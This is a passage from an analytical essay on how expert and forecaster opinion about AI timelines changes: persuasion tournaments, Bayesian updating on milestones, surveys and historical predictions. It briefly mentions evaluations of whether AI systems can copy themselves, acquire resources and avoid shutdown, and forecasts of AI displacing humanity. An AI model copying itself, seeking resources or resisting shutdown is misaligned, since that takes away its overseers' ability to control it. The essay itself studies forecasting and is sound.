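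Björkegren's own results cast more doubt on reading yields as forecasts of AI progress. He added open models, which anyone can download and modify, such as Meta's Llama, for a total of 23 open releases and 24 closed ones. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was almost zero. Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both kinds, so if investors were reacting to news about how soon AGI would arrive, yields should have moved in the same direction around both. Investors may instead have been reacting to who would profit from AI, or the release dates may have coincided with other news. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he also found no meaningful difference in how yields moved between releases that made the Metaculus date earlier and those that made it later.

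Researchers disagree even about whether investors came to expect more growth or less. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that yields fell because investors expected more. When the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so its debt becomes safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year should lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Yields on ten-year bonds fell by 0.09 percentage points around the 17 releases in the earlier version of the study. By that calculation, each release raised expected growth by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point, which is much more plausible than a large fall in growth or in the risk of extinction.

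There is some evidence against this explanation too. If investors thought US government debt had become safer, the cost of insuring against a default should have fallen around the releases, but it showed no strong pattern. Shares in Nvidia, which sells chips to several AI companies, mostly behaved as they did around random dates. News important enough to move the Treasury market might be expected to move Nvidia's share price too, but that price is so volatile that a moderate effect would be hard to see.

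The yields also don't show when investors expect AGI. A ten-year bond bought in 2025 pays out in 2035, so its yield has little reason to change if investors move their AGI forecast from 2045 to 2040. A thirty-year yield should react more. In the study, however, yields fell by similar amounts across maturities around releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier. Investors may have learned something from these releases, but nobody can yet say whether it was about growth, inflation, public debt or AI timelines.

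### Officials

Researchers have surveyed policymakers much less than the public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identifies only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI, in which Horowitz and Khan asked 690 local officials about uses such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery. The newer study surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT drew wide attention. Over that period, support for government regulation of AI grew to a majority among Republican officials, as was already the case among Democrats. Other AI news that year may have contributed to the change, and officials could want regulation because of fake videos or lost jobs without expecting human-level AI any sooner.

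Evidence about demonstrations given to officials in person is mostly anecdotal. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing remarks written by ChatGPT, in a voice that software had cloned from his speeches. The recording was an effective way to show colleagues what AI could already do, but Blumenthal at least didn't need it to persuade him that AI deserved attention, since he had called the hearing beforehand.

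President Biden signed a long executive order on AI that October. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard a cloned voice. Reed also said that Biden had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which the villain is an AI. Reed's account makes it plausible that demonstrations increased the president's concern about fraud and deception, but Reed did not say when Biden expected more advanced AI. Like South Korea's AI plan after AlphaGo, the order was too elaborate to be a response to any one event.

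## Whether time settles disputes better than argument

In January 1776 Thomas Paine published *Common Sense*, a pamphlet urging Britain's American colonies to break away. He expected many readers to dislike it, and he blamed habit. People who have never thought of a thing as wrong assume it is right, he argued, and at first they loudly defend custom. "But the Tumult soon subsides," he wrote. "Time makes more Converts than Reason." This is an odd opening for a work of argument, especially one that many historians credit with winning over colonists within months.

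The physicist Max Planck made a harsher version of the claim in his *Scientific Autobiography*, published after he died in 1947. He wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it, not because it convinces them. The German sentence, printed in Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth*, is a little milder than the English translation, since the verb *pflegt* means only that this usually happens.

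Time could change opinion about AI timelines in several ways, and each should produce a different pattern. Events may settle the question, as when a forecaster says that no machine will win a certain medal by 2025 and one does. In that case, the same people change their minds soon after the news. Alternatively, doubters may leave a field while newcomers with other views join it, so that average opinion changes although no individual's does. Or a sound argument may take years to reach people and stop seeming strange, in which case individuals change their minds gradually, without any particular news. Paine apparently meant this gradual process, and Planck meant the replacement of doubters by newcomers. But if arguments merely spread slowly, people were still persuaded by argument.

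### Darwin's readers and the deaths of leading biologists

Planck had a personal grievance when he wrote his famous sentence. In the passage before it, quoted in *A Conservative Revolutionary*, he recalls that nobody would listen to his theoretical proof, which he considered conclusive, over the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach. They held that heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one is much like a weight falling. Planck thought the two were fundamentally different, because nothing can completely undo the flow of heat.

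Planck's own story doesn't fit his principle very well. He recalled in the same book that his view prevailed through Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory, for reasons unrelated to the arguments he had made. Ostwald, who had long denied that atoms exist, accepted them by 1909 after new experiments, and lived until 1932. Mach rejected them until his death. So at least one of the three men Planck named changed his mind because of evidence, though on a related question.

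The philosopher David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the principle more systematically in *Science* in 1978. They took 67 British scientists who were already adults when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and worked out when each accepted that species evolve. About three quarters had done so by 1869. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted the idea, a correlation of about 0.3 at most.

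Everyone in that sample was an adult from the start, so the three quarters had either changed their minds or formed an opinion for the first time, and generational replacement played no part. The study can't separate the effect of Darwin's arguments from that of later discoveries. Still, ten years is fast for such a large claim to gain acceptance, and the *Origin* was itself one long argument. Other tests have also contradicted Planck. Peter Messeri found in 1988 that older geologists had, if anything, accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones.

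Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, acknowledge that such tests have given Planck little support. They suspected he might be right about ordinary research, where there is no overwhelming new truth and scientists compete for attention. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61, and used an algorithm to find papers on the same topics as each one's recent work. This gave them 3,076 small subfields that had lost an eminent scientist. They compared these with 31,142 subfields whose eminent scientists were of similar age and standing and still alive. The two sets had followed similar trends before the deaths.

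After a star died, papers by that person's former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Total output hardly changed. The additional papers were unusually influential. The number in the most cited 1% of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter didn't rise. The growth came from papers that cited nothing from within the subfield, and their authors were mostly newcomers from other fields rather than the star's established rivals.

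This is good evidence that a leading figure can hold a field back, but it doesn't show whether anyone's beliefs changed, because Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants. The newcomers may have held the same opinions for years and not wanted to challenge a famous person in that person's own field, which is the explanation the economists favour. They found little sign that stars had used grants or journals to keep others out. They also warn against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences.

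The makeup of the AI research field changes mainly through growth. Half of those who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey had worked in their area for five years or less, so over a decade newcomers could change average opinion a great deal. But newcomers alone can't explain the shift that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between mid-2022 and late 2023, researchers' average probability of HLMI by 2060 rose from 50% to about 60%. Even on the generous assumption that a fifth of the 2023 respondents had joined the field since the earlier survey, if everyone else still averaged 50%, every newcomer would have had to be certain of HLMI by 2060 to bring the average up to 60%, so people already in the field must have changed their forecasts.

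### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest test of whether argument settles disputes from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers designed the process to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

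The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's view in four months.

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people who start with the same assumptions can't knowingly hold different probabilities, even if each has seen different evidence. When one of them learns that the other gives a much higher number, she should suspect that he knows something she doesn't, and adjust her own. The tournament's participants kept disagreeing, so they either started from different assumptions or didn't regard the other side's numbers as evidence.

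Alexander suggested a more ordinary explanation, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also covering a dozen other subjects. On this view, argument hadn't been given enough time to work.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded the project, and its staff helped choose the worried group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

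The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports how likely sceptical and worried participants thought AI was to cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group had become less worried.

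Even this movement came in good part from news outside the study. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked people why they had changed their forecasts. Six of the worried participants had become less worried. Three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI's dangers after GPT-4's release, which persuaded them that society might respond better than they had feared.

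Alexander's explanation, that arguments spread slowly, can't account for this disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so both had heard and understood them but weren't convinced.

The result is weaker evidence about people with less firm opinions, because the institute chose participants who disagreed strongly and left out anyone near the middle, who might have been easier to persuade. Argument had probably also persuaded the worried participants earlier. Nobody has seen AI destroy a civilisation, so they must have arrived at 25% largely through reasoning.

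The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary debated why. One suggested that people who predict a break with history must rely on theory because they have no precedent to cite, whereas people who expect continuity can cite the past. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that it is a bad sign when an argument fails to persuade people chosen for their forecasting records. Both points seem right. Distrusting such arguments was a reasonable general policy, but it would make the sceptics slow to anticipate anything unprecedented.

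Results from other fields are somewhat more encouraging. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Several described learning when their own theory holds and when the other person's does. These collaborators could often run an experiment together, which people arguing about the year 2100 can't do.

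### What each side said would move it

Since neither side was convincing the other, participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much answering each question would be expected to narrow the gap, weighting each possible answer by how likely people thought it was.

The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Either answer should bring the sceptics and the worried group closer together. Sceptics said such a finding would worry them more, because it would confirm in practice what they had only heard argued. If nobody found these abilities, the worried group would relax somewhat, since years of progress would have passed without them.

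Participants expected the answer to narrow their disagreement only slightly. Among pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, the median pair began 22.7 percentage points apart and expected to be 21.48 points apart once the answer was known, a reduction of about 5%. If every further question were as useful and unrelated to the others, it would take about 13 of them to halve the disagreement. Real questions about AI overlap heavily, so the number would be larger.

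A hypothetical example from the report shows why the effect is so small. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some alarming discovery at 20%. Her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 3.37% if the discovery happens and fall to 0.41% if it doesn't. More than tripling her estimate is a large response to one discovery, but it still leaves her far below someone who says 25%.

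The two groups also wanted to know different things. Sceptics would respond most to new lethal technologies or to AI systems harmfully seeking power. The worried participants cared more about progress in *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Neither group would have learned much from general improvements in AI performance or from AI's economic effects over the next few years. This suggests that milestones may not end the debate, because a game or an examination mostly measures performance. Some questions were *divergent cruxes*, whose answers were expected to push people further apart.

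Both groups wanted to know whether their own peers would become more or less worried by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new information, though conformity could also explain it. If they are right, an event could change the views of many people who never examined it themselves.

The sceptics and the worried participants largely agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humanity as the main force determining the future, the worried group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. If nothing of the kind has happened by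 2060, that will be evidence against the worried group's view. The sceptics' date can't be shown to be too early until 2450, but it would prove too late if AI displaced humanity sooner.

### The Olympiad and other surprises

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of these were about what AI systems could do. Three concerned *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

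| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The median expert had expected an Olympiad gold in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a system had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. Participants had made their last forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release and less than three years before these announcements.

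Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the four outcomes were independent, but all four depended on improvements in language models. Someone who underestimated those improvements once would be wrong four times, so the real margin is much smaller, though it still favours the experts on AI.

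Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found experts and superforecasters almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated how cheap clean hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture. A simple rule of predicting no change was more accurate than the individual forecasters, partly because so many questions were about rare events that didn't occur. Sceptics in the later collaboration tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. That would have been a good assumption across the tournament, failing mainly on questions about AI, the subject in dispute.

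The institute had also hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found no meaningful correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and the risks they expected by 2100. Three years of events usefully showed who was better at short-run forecasting, but didn't settle the two sides' disagreement about long-term risk.

The Olympiad also settled a smaller disagreement. In late 2021 Christiano debated the speed of AI progress at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to warn about advanced AI. Christiano expected progress to accelerate fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. They had trouble finding near-term events on which their predictions differed, but the Olympiad was one. Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by the end of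 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

Yudkowsky had given AI's success at the Olympiad about twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted them equally should afterwards have trusted Yudkowsky's picture about twice as much as Christiano's, if the Olympiad was a fair test. That is a small change after four years of waiting. If AI had failed, the reader would have learned almost nothing, because Christiano had given failure a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky up to 84%. Time settles a dispute quickly only if the two sides make clearly different predictions, and people who disagree about the distant future often make similar predictions about the next year.

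One of the tournament's timeline questions has a similar imbalance. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have assigned nine times as much probability to the result as the superforecasters. If he doesn't, the result will barely distinguish the two groups' forecasts, because the superforecasters will have given it 99% and the experts 91%.

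### Whether the forecasters moved

Forecasters who prove wrong change sides only if they respond to the error. To see whether they do, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) now does this with a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, whom it surveys roughly every month. It also questions superforecasters.

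In the panel update of June 2026, superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, although nobody had organised a debate between the two rounds. This suggests that superforecasters, who had more to correct, did correct more. Both averages moved only slightly, though, and some individuals moved much further in either direction.

In spring 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on at least one question, predicting that AI would manage eight-hour software tasks two years sooner. In the tournament, superforecasters had expected the Olympiad gold five years later than experts did. This doesn't show that the same people came to expect faster progress than experts, because the panel and the tournament have different members and the questions cover different abilities. But superforecasters as a group no longer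 look especially reluctant to expect rapid near-term progress.

Both groups may still be correcting too little. Forecasters who had fully corrected for their past mistakes would be surprised about as often by slow progress as by fast progress. The tournament's AI surprises were all in one direction, and METR's result for Mythos in May 2026 surprised the panel in the same direction, though one result isn't enough to establish a pattern.

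The groups now give similar dates for software tasks, but they have not come closer together on every subject. The collaboration examined their disagreement about catastrophe and about how long humanity would remain in charge, and neither the Olympiad nor a chart of software tasks bears directly on those questions. Two people could update sensibly on every result and agree about AI's abilities in 2028, yet still differ by centuries on how long humanity will remain in charge.

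### Yudkowsky's fire alarm and Grace's reply

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event would bring agreement before advanced AI arrived. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups, whereas about 98% would have been expected if the students had acted independently. In the groups that didn't report it, each student saw that the others seemed calm and stayed put.

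Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm mainly solves this social problem. Many people who hear one don't believe there is a fire, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. He expected nothing equivalent for AI. There would be signs, but "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable", and none of them would make it generally acceptable to treat AGI as near.

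Yudkowsky supported this with examples of people who misjudged their own inventions, such as Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also described questioning a panel of prominent AI researchers who had been confident that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very sure AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. He argued that if researchers find it so hard to say what won't happen in two years, their impression that AGI is decades away can't be based on much knowledge of how to build it. In his view, they are mostly reporting how difficult AGI feels with present tools, and it may keep feeling that difficult until shortly before someone succeeds.

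Grace replied in 2021 in *Beyond Fire Alarms*. She agreed that groups can get stuck, but doubted that real alarms work as he described, since people often ignore them. When an alarm does get people to move, it may be by giving them more evidence or a respectable excuse to leave. Less dramatic events, such as one person speaking up or an official warning, can do the same. A group can also be partly mobilised, so people worried about AI needn't wait for a single decisive signal or despair if none comes.

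Yudkowsky said that no event would produce agreement among experts, and so far none has. GPT-4 changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds but not LeCun's. METR's report of November 2026 comes closer to an alarm than anything before it, but it was open to dispute in just the way Yudkowsky predicted, not least because Anthropic had withheld much of the evidence.

Yudkowsky was less successful if his essay is read as predicting that opinion would stay put in the meantime. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2042 between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, and several hundred scientists and executives publicly called AI an extinction risk in May 2023. Grace's expectation of gradual change describes this better, but it is also easier to meet, because almost any movement short of a sudden consensus would fit it. Yudkowsky's expectation would have failed if a single event had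 brought the field together, which hasn't happened in nine years.

His explanation is more doubtful than his prediction. If researchers had privately expected AGI soon and only been afraid to look foolish, they could have said so in AI Impacts' surveys, which don't publish names. Yet in both 2016 and 2022, the respondents' combined forecast was around 2060. Embarrassment can't explain those answers, but the other effect in the smoke experiment might. A student who sees two other people stay calm may sincerely conclude that the smoke is harmless, and would write the same on an anonymous form.

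## Whether a shift in opinion is evidence about when advanced AI will arrive

Someone who shortens her AI timeline because experts have shortened theirs is reasoning like the students in the smoky room, who took one another's calm as evidence about whether there was a fire. Whether she should do so depends on how much evidence the event that changed the experts' minds provided, and how much of that evidence she had already taken into account.

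### How far a milestone should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to short timelines (HLMI before 2040) and 80% to long ones. Next year a machine will enter a contest that no machine has won. She thinks it has a 60% chance of winning if timelines are short and 30% if they are long, because the kind of progress that leads to early HLMI would also help it win.

Of 100 equally likely futures, 20 have short timelines and 80 have long ones. The machine wins in 12 of the 20 and in 24 of the 80. If it wins, she knows she is in one of those 36 futures. Timelines are short in 12 of them, so her probability of short timelines rises from 20% to 33%. The machine loses in the other 64 futures. Timelines are short in 8 of those, so a loss would lower her probability to 12.5%.

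The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. For a win, it is 60/30, or 2. Multiplying her odds on short timelines by 2 raises them from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of about 33%, which is the same answer as counting futures gives.

If she had instead given the machine a 90% chance of winning with short timelines and 80% with long ones, a win would raise her probability of short timelines only to 22%, because she thought a win was likely either way. A loss would lower it to 11%, a much bigger change. Deep Blue's victory was an expected success for anyone who, like Seirawan, thought the human champion was bound to lose by 2007 at the latest.

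Failures are evidence too, though they seldom make the news. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that advanced AI will arrive soon at 20%, and thinks machines have a 60% chance of winning a given contest if it will and a 30% chance if it won't. If machines win one such contest and lose a separate one, the forecaster should end at 22%. Someone who heard only about the win would end at 33%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written the year after ChatGPT's release, points out that AI had still not mastered laundry folding or the video game Angry Birds. Both were milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, and probably few people changed their forecasts because of either failure.

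The forecaster's possible answers after the contest average out to her answer before it. She has a 36% chance of moving to 33.3% and a 64% chance of moving to 12.5%, and 0.36 × 33.3 + 0.64 × 12.5 = 20. The same holds for any chances she chose, so she can never expect evidence to move her up or down on average. If she were 90% sure that the machine would win, and would still move to 33.3% if it won and 12.5% if it lost, she should already be saying 31%. The rule applies to the probability of HLMI by a fixed year, but not to the 50% year, which can predictably move later, as it did for the forecaster who thought the yearly chance never changed.

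Mowshowitz relied on similar reasoning when he wrote that people who made major updates after METR's report on Anthropic were probably wise to do so, but must have misjudged the evidence before. A large update doesn't by itself show that the earlier forecast was a misjudgment. A forecaster might think short timelines are 20% likely, and that a milestone has a 10% chance of happening if timelines are short and a 1% chance if they are long. She would then give the milestone less than a 3% chance overall, but seeing it would raise her probability of short timelines to 71%. Not seeing it would lower that probability only to 18.5%. So someone who reasons perfectly can make small moves toward longer timelines for years, then one huge move toward shorter ones. Mowshowitz's complaint is stronger where the evidence was already public, as much of it was in November 2026. A long run of updates in one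 direction is also more suspicious than one large update, which is why Tadepalli distrusted that month's revisions.

### What an expert's change of mind adds

Suppose the machine has won the original contest, and a reader has moved from 20% to 33%. The next day she learns that AI researchers, who also began at 20%, have moved to 33% too. If they saw only the result and reasoned as she did, she could have predicted their shift, so it gives her no new evidence. If she treats it as evidence as strong as the win, she counts the win twice, doubling her odds again and ending at 50%. This mistake is easy to make when the same article reports a milestone and the change in expert opinion that followed.

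The researchers' shift is additional evidence if they have seen more than she has. If they had moved to 50%, their odds would have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. The contest accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of two reflects whatever else they know, or think they know. A reader who trusts them should apply only that remaining factor. Their not moving at all would also be informative. They may have expected the win, or they may know that the machine used a method that works for nothing else, in which case her own 33% is too high.

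One might reply that experts always know more than the public, so shifts in their opinion always add information. METR's researchers certainly knew more in November 2026, because Anthropic redacted much of what they had seen. For outsiders, the researchers' change of mind was almost the only sign of what the redacted evidence contained.

Mowshowitz thinks even their reaction was predictable. People inside the companies had been saying publicly that what they could see pointed to short timelines, so readers should have expected others with the same access to agree. But readers had more reason to discount what company staff said about their own employers than what METR said. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If a well-informed outsider could be that far below METR's estimate, the private evidence was probably quite informative.

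Access to private evidence doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel laureates in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting* put the chance of this at about 6%, on its own interpretation of the term. It also put the chance of AI at least that powerful within ten years above 50%. METR found that Claude still mostly assisted Anthropic's researchers, so the company's date looks too early, even though its staff were right about the direction.

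Most of the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys don't work at the leading companies, and they learn about new models from the same releases as everyone else. The reply could still be right about them if they interpret those releases better than other people do. They are clearly better at understanding how a machine achieved something. McCarthy, for example, could explain why Deep Blue's search would fail on a much wider board, and a reader who understood his explanation learned more from it than from any date he might have given.

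It is much less clear that experts are better at turning such knowledge into a timeline. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between researchers' forecasts for milestones and their forecasts for human-level AI. Metaculus forecasters also shortened their timelines before the surveyed researchers did, so a reader who had followed the same news as those forecasters would have learned little from the researchers' shift in 2023.

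### Samples and definitions

The date experts forecast can change between surveys because different people answer. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants in AGI conferences gave 2040 as the year by which advanced AI had a 50% chance of arriving, a decade earlier than the most-cited AI authors did. In a 2016 survey, authors from two machine-learning conferences gave 2061, although for a harder definition. Treating these dates as a series would show a trend even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing each group only with itself, or giving the groups the same weight in every survey, avoids this problem.

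Nobody knows what the people missing from a collection of published predictions would have said. In a 2016 study for Coefficient Giving, Luke Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people Kruel had interviewed. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assembled the original collection. The institute had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and its co-founder Yudkowsky was one of the futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers with different friends would have found different forecasts. A survey that starts from a complete list of names, such as everyone who published at a particular conference, avoids this problem, though some people on the list won't answer.

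Differences in definition can mislead as much as differences in sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from RAND, correctly says in its summary that "high-level machine intelligence" in AI Impacts' surveys means outperforming people at every task. But its methods chapter presents AI Impacts' results under Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, which requires only doing most professions at least as well as a typical human. A reader who thought both surveys asked the same question would see the forecast move from 2040 in the 2013 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, and would conclude that researchers had become more sceptical during the decade of AlphaGo and GPT-4. Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors list conflated concepts among the errors they had to correct, but they apparently missed this one.

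Comparing dates from different surveys requires reading the exact question and, because of the framing effect, checking the form of the answer. For statements made outside surveys, RAND's review suggests asking which of three stages a person has in mind. A capability may first exist inside the company that developed it, come into wide use later, and measurably change the economy later still. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right. Someone who gives the first date in an interview about research and the second in an interview about jobs hasn't necessarily changed her mind.

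### Copying

A reader can't tell how much separate evidence experts have by counting how many have changed their minds. For example, three experts might each say that what they have seen doubles the odds of short timelines. If each has separate evidence, a reader who starts at 20% should double her odds three times, from 1:4 to 2:1, or 67%. If two of them are simply trusting the third, she should double her odds only once, to 1:2, or 33%.

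The futurists' 18 forecasts in Muehlhauser's collection look like more than a quarter of all the evidence, but they may not be independent, because the people who made them either belonged to the same mailing lists or were in regular contact with members. The same caution applies to Christiano, Patel and Cotra in November 2026. Someone who defers to a well-informed colleague may improve her own forecast, but she gives no new evidence to a reader who has already heard from the colleague.

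RAND's review argues that the shift toward shorter timelines is a stronger signal because it appears in several independent methods: surveys, prediction markets, and models based on computing power. It also acknowledges that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors alike. Because the calculations differ, their agreement helps rule out a fault in any single method, such as a change in who answered a survey. It gives much less protection against a shared mistake, because the people making the calculations follow the same releases and read one another's work.

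Investment is weak evidence for a similar reason. The big technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which the review treats as an implicit forecast. But it also notes that the biggest investors often make the boldest predictions, and that a company may invest mainly to keep a rival from building advanced AI first. If a forecaster shortened her timeline because of the spending, and a company cited forecasters like her to justify more spending, each would be using the other as evidence.

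The best way to avoid counting the same evidence more than once is to collect forecasts before the forecasters talk to each other, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its 2022 tournament. If they have already talked, a reader can ask each expert what evidence changed their mind and count each piece once. If three experts all name METR's report, the reader should read that report.

A shift in opinion can also affect when advanced AI arrives. RAND's review gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chipmaker knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner might likewise attract money and talent that bring it closer. They might instead frighten governments into slowing it down, and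 would then look mistaken partly because people had believed them.

### Milestones reached by narrow methods

The forecaster in the original example considered only whether the machine would win, not how. Suppose she now gives a 40% chance, if timelines are short, that it wins using a general learning method and a 20% chance that it wins using a method designed only for this contest. If timelines are long, the chances are 5% and 25%. The totals are still 60% and 30%. A win with the general method should now raise her probability of short timelines from 20% to 67%, while a win with the specialised method should lower it to 17%.

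So van Gelder could reasonably take Deep Blue's success as a reason to expect human-level AI to take longer. On these numbers, a forecaster who knew only that the machine had won would be right to move to 33%, but should return to the earlier estimate after learning about the custom chess chips.

Expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write with human specialists, show how commercial success can mislead in the same way. In the 1980s, an expert system called R1 helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser's study for Coefficient Giving quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article in which the senior researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank contended that such systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques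 that cheaper computers had made practical. The systems did save money, but they could not learn or handle anything outside their narrow subject.

Muehlhauser also quotes an earlier *Fortune* article on the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that because a simple program works, more of the same will produce real intelligence. A reader can avoid this mistake by finding out how the machine succeeded and whether its method works on problems it wasn't designed for. AlphaGo's method passed a limited version of this test when AlphaZero mastered chess and shogi. The test is harder to apply when a company keeps its methods secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. In such cases, performance on unfamiliar tasks is the best available substitute.

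### Whether past forecasts of human-level AI deserve weight

Even without all these problems, a shift in opinion would be weak evidence if the people who shifted were bad at forecasting. Many sceptics think the history of AI proves that they are, because researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s and have always been wrong.

Muehlhauser tested this impression for Coefficient Giving in 2016. He read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context, but didn't score forecasts numerically. He concluded that optimism had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how extreme it was. Simon famously claimed that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he also predicted that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as working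 in rough surroundings and serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it, and the article contained other plain errors.

Some early forecasts were as bad as their reputation. In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978. By 1970, he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

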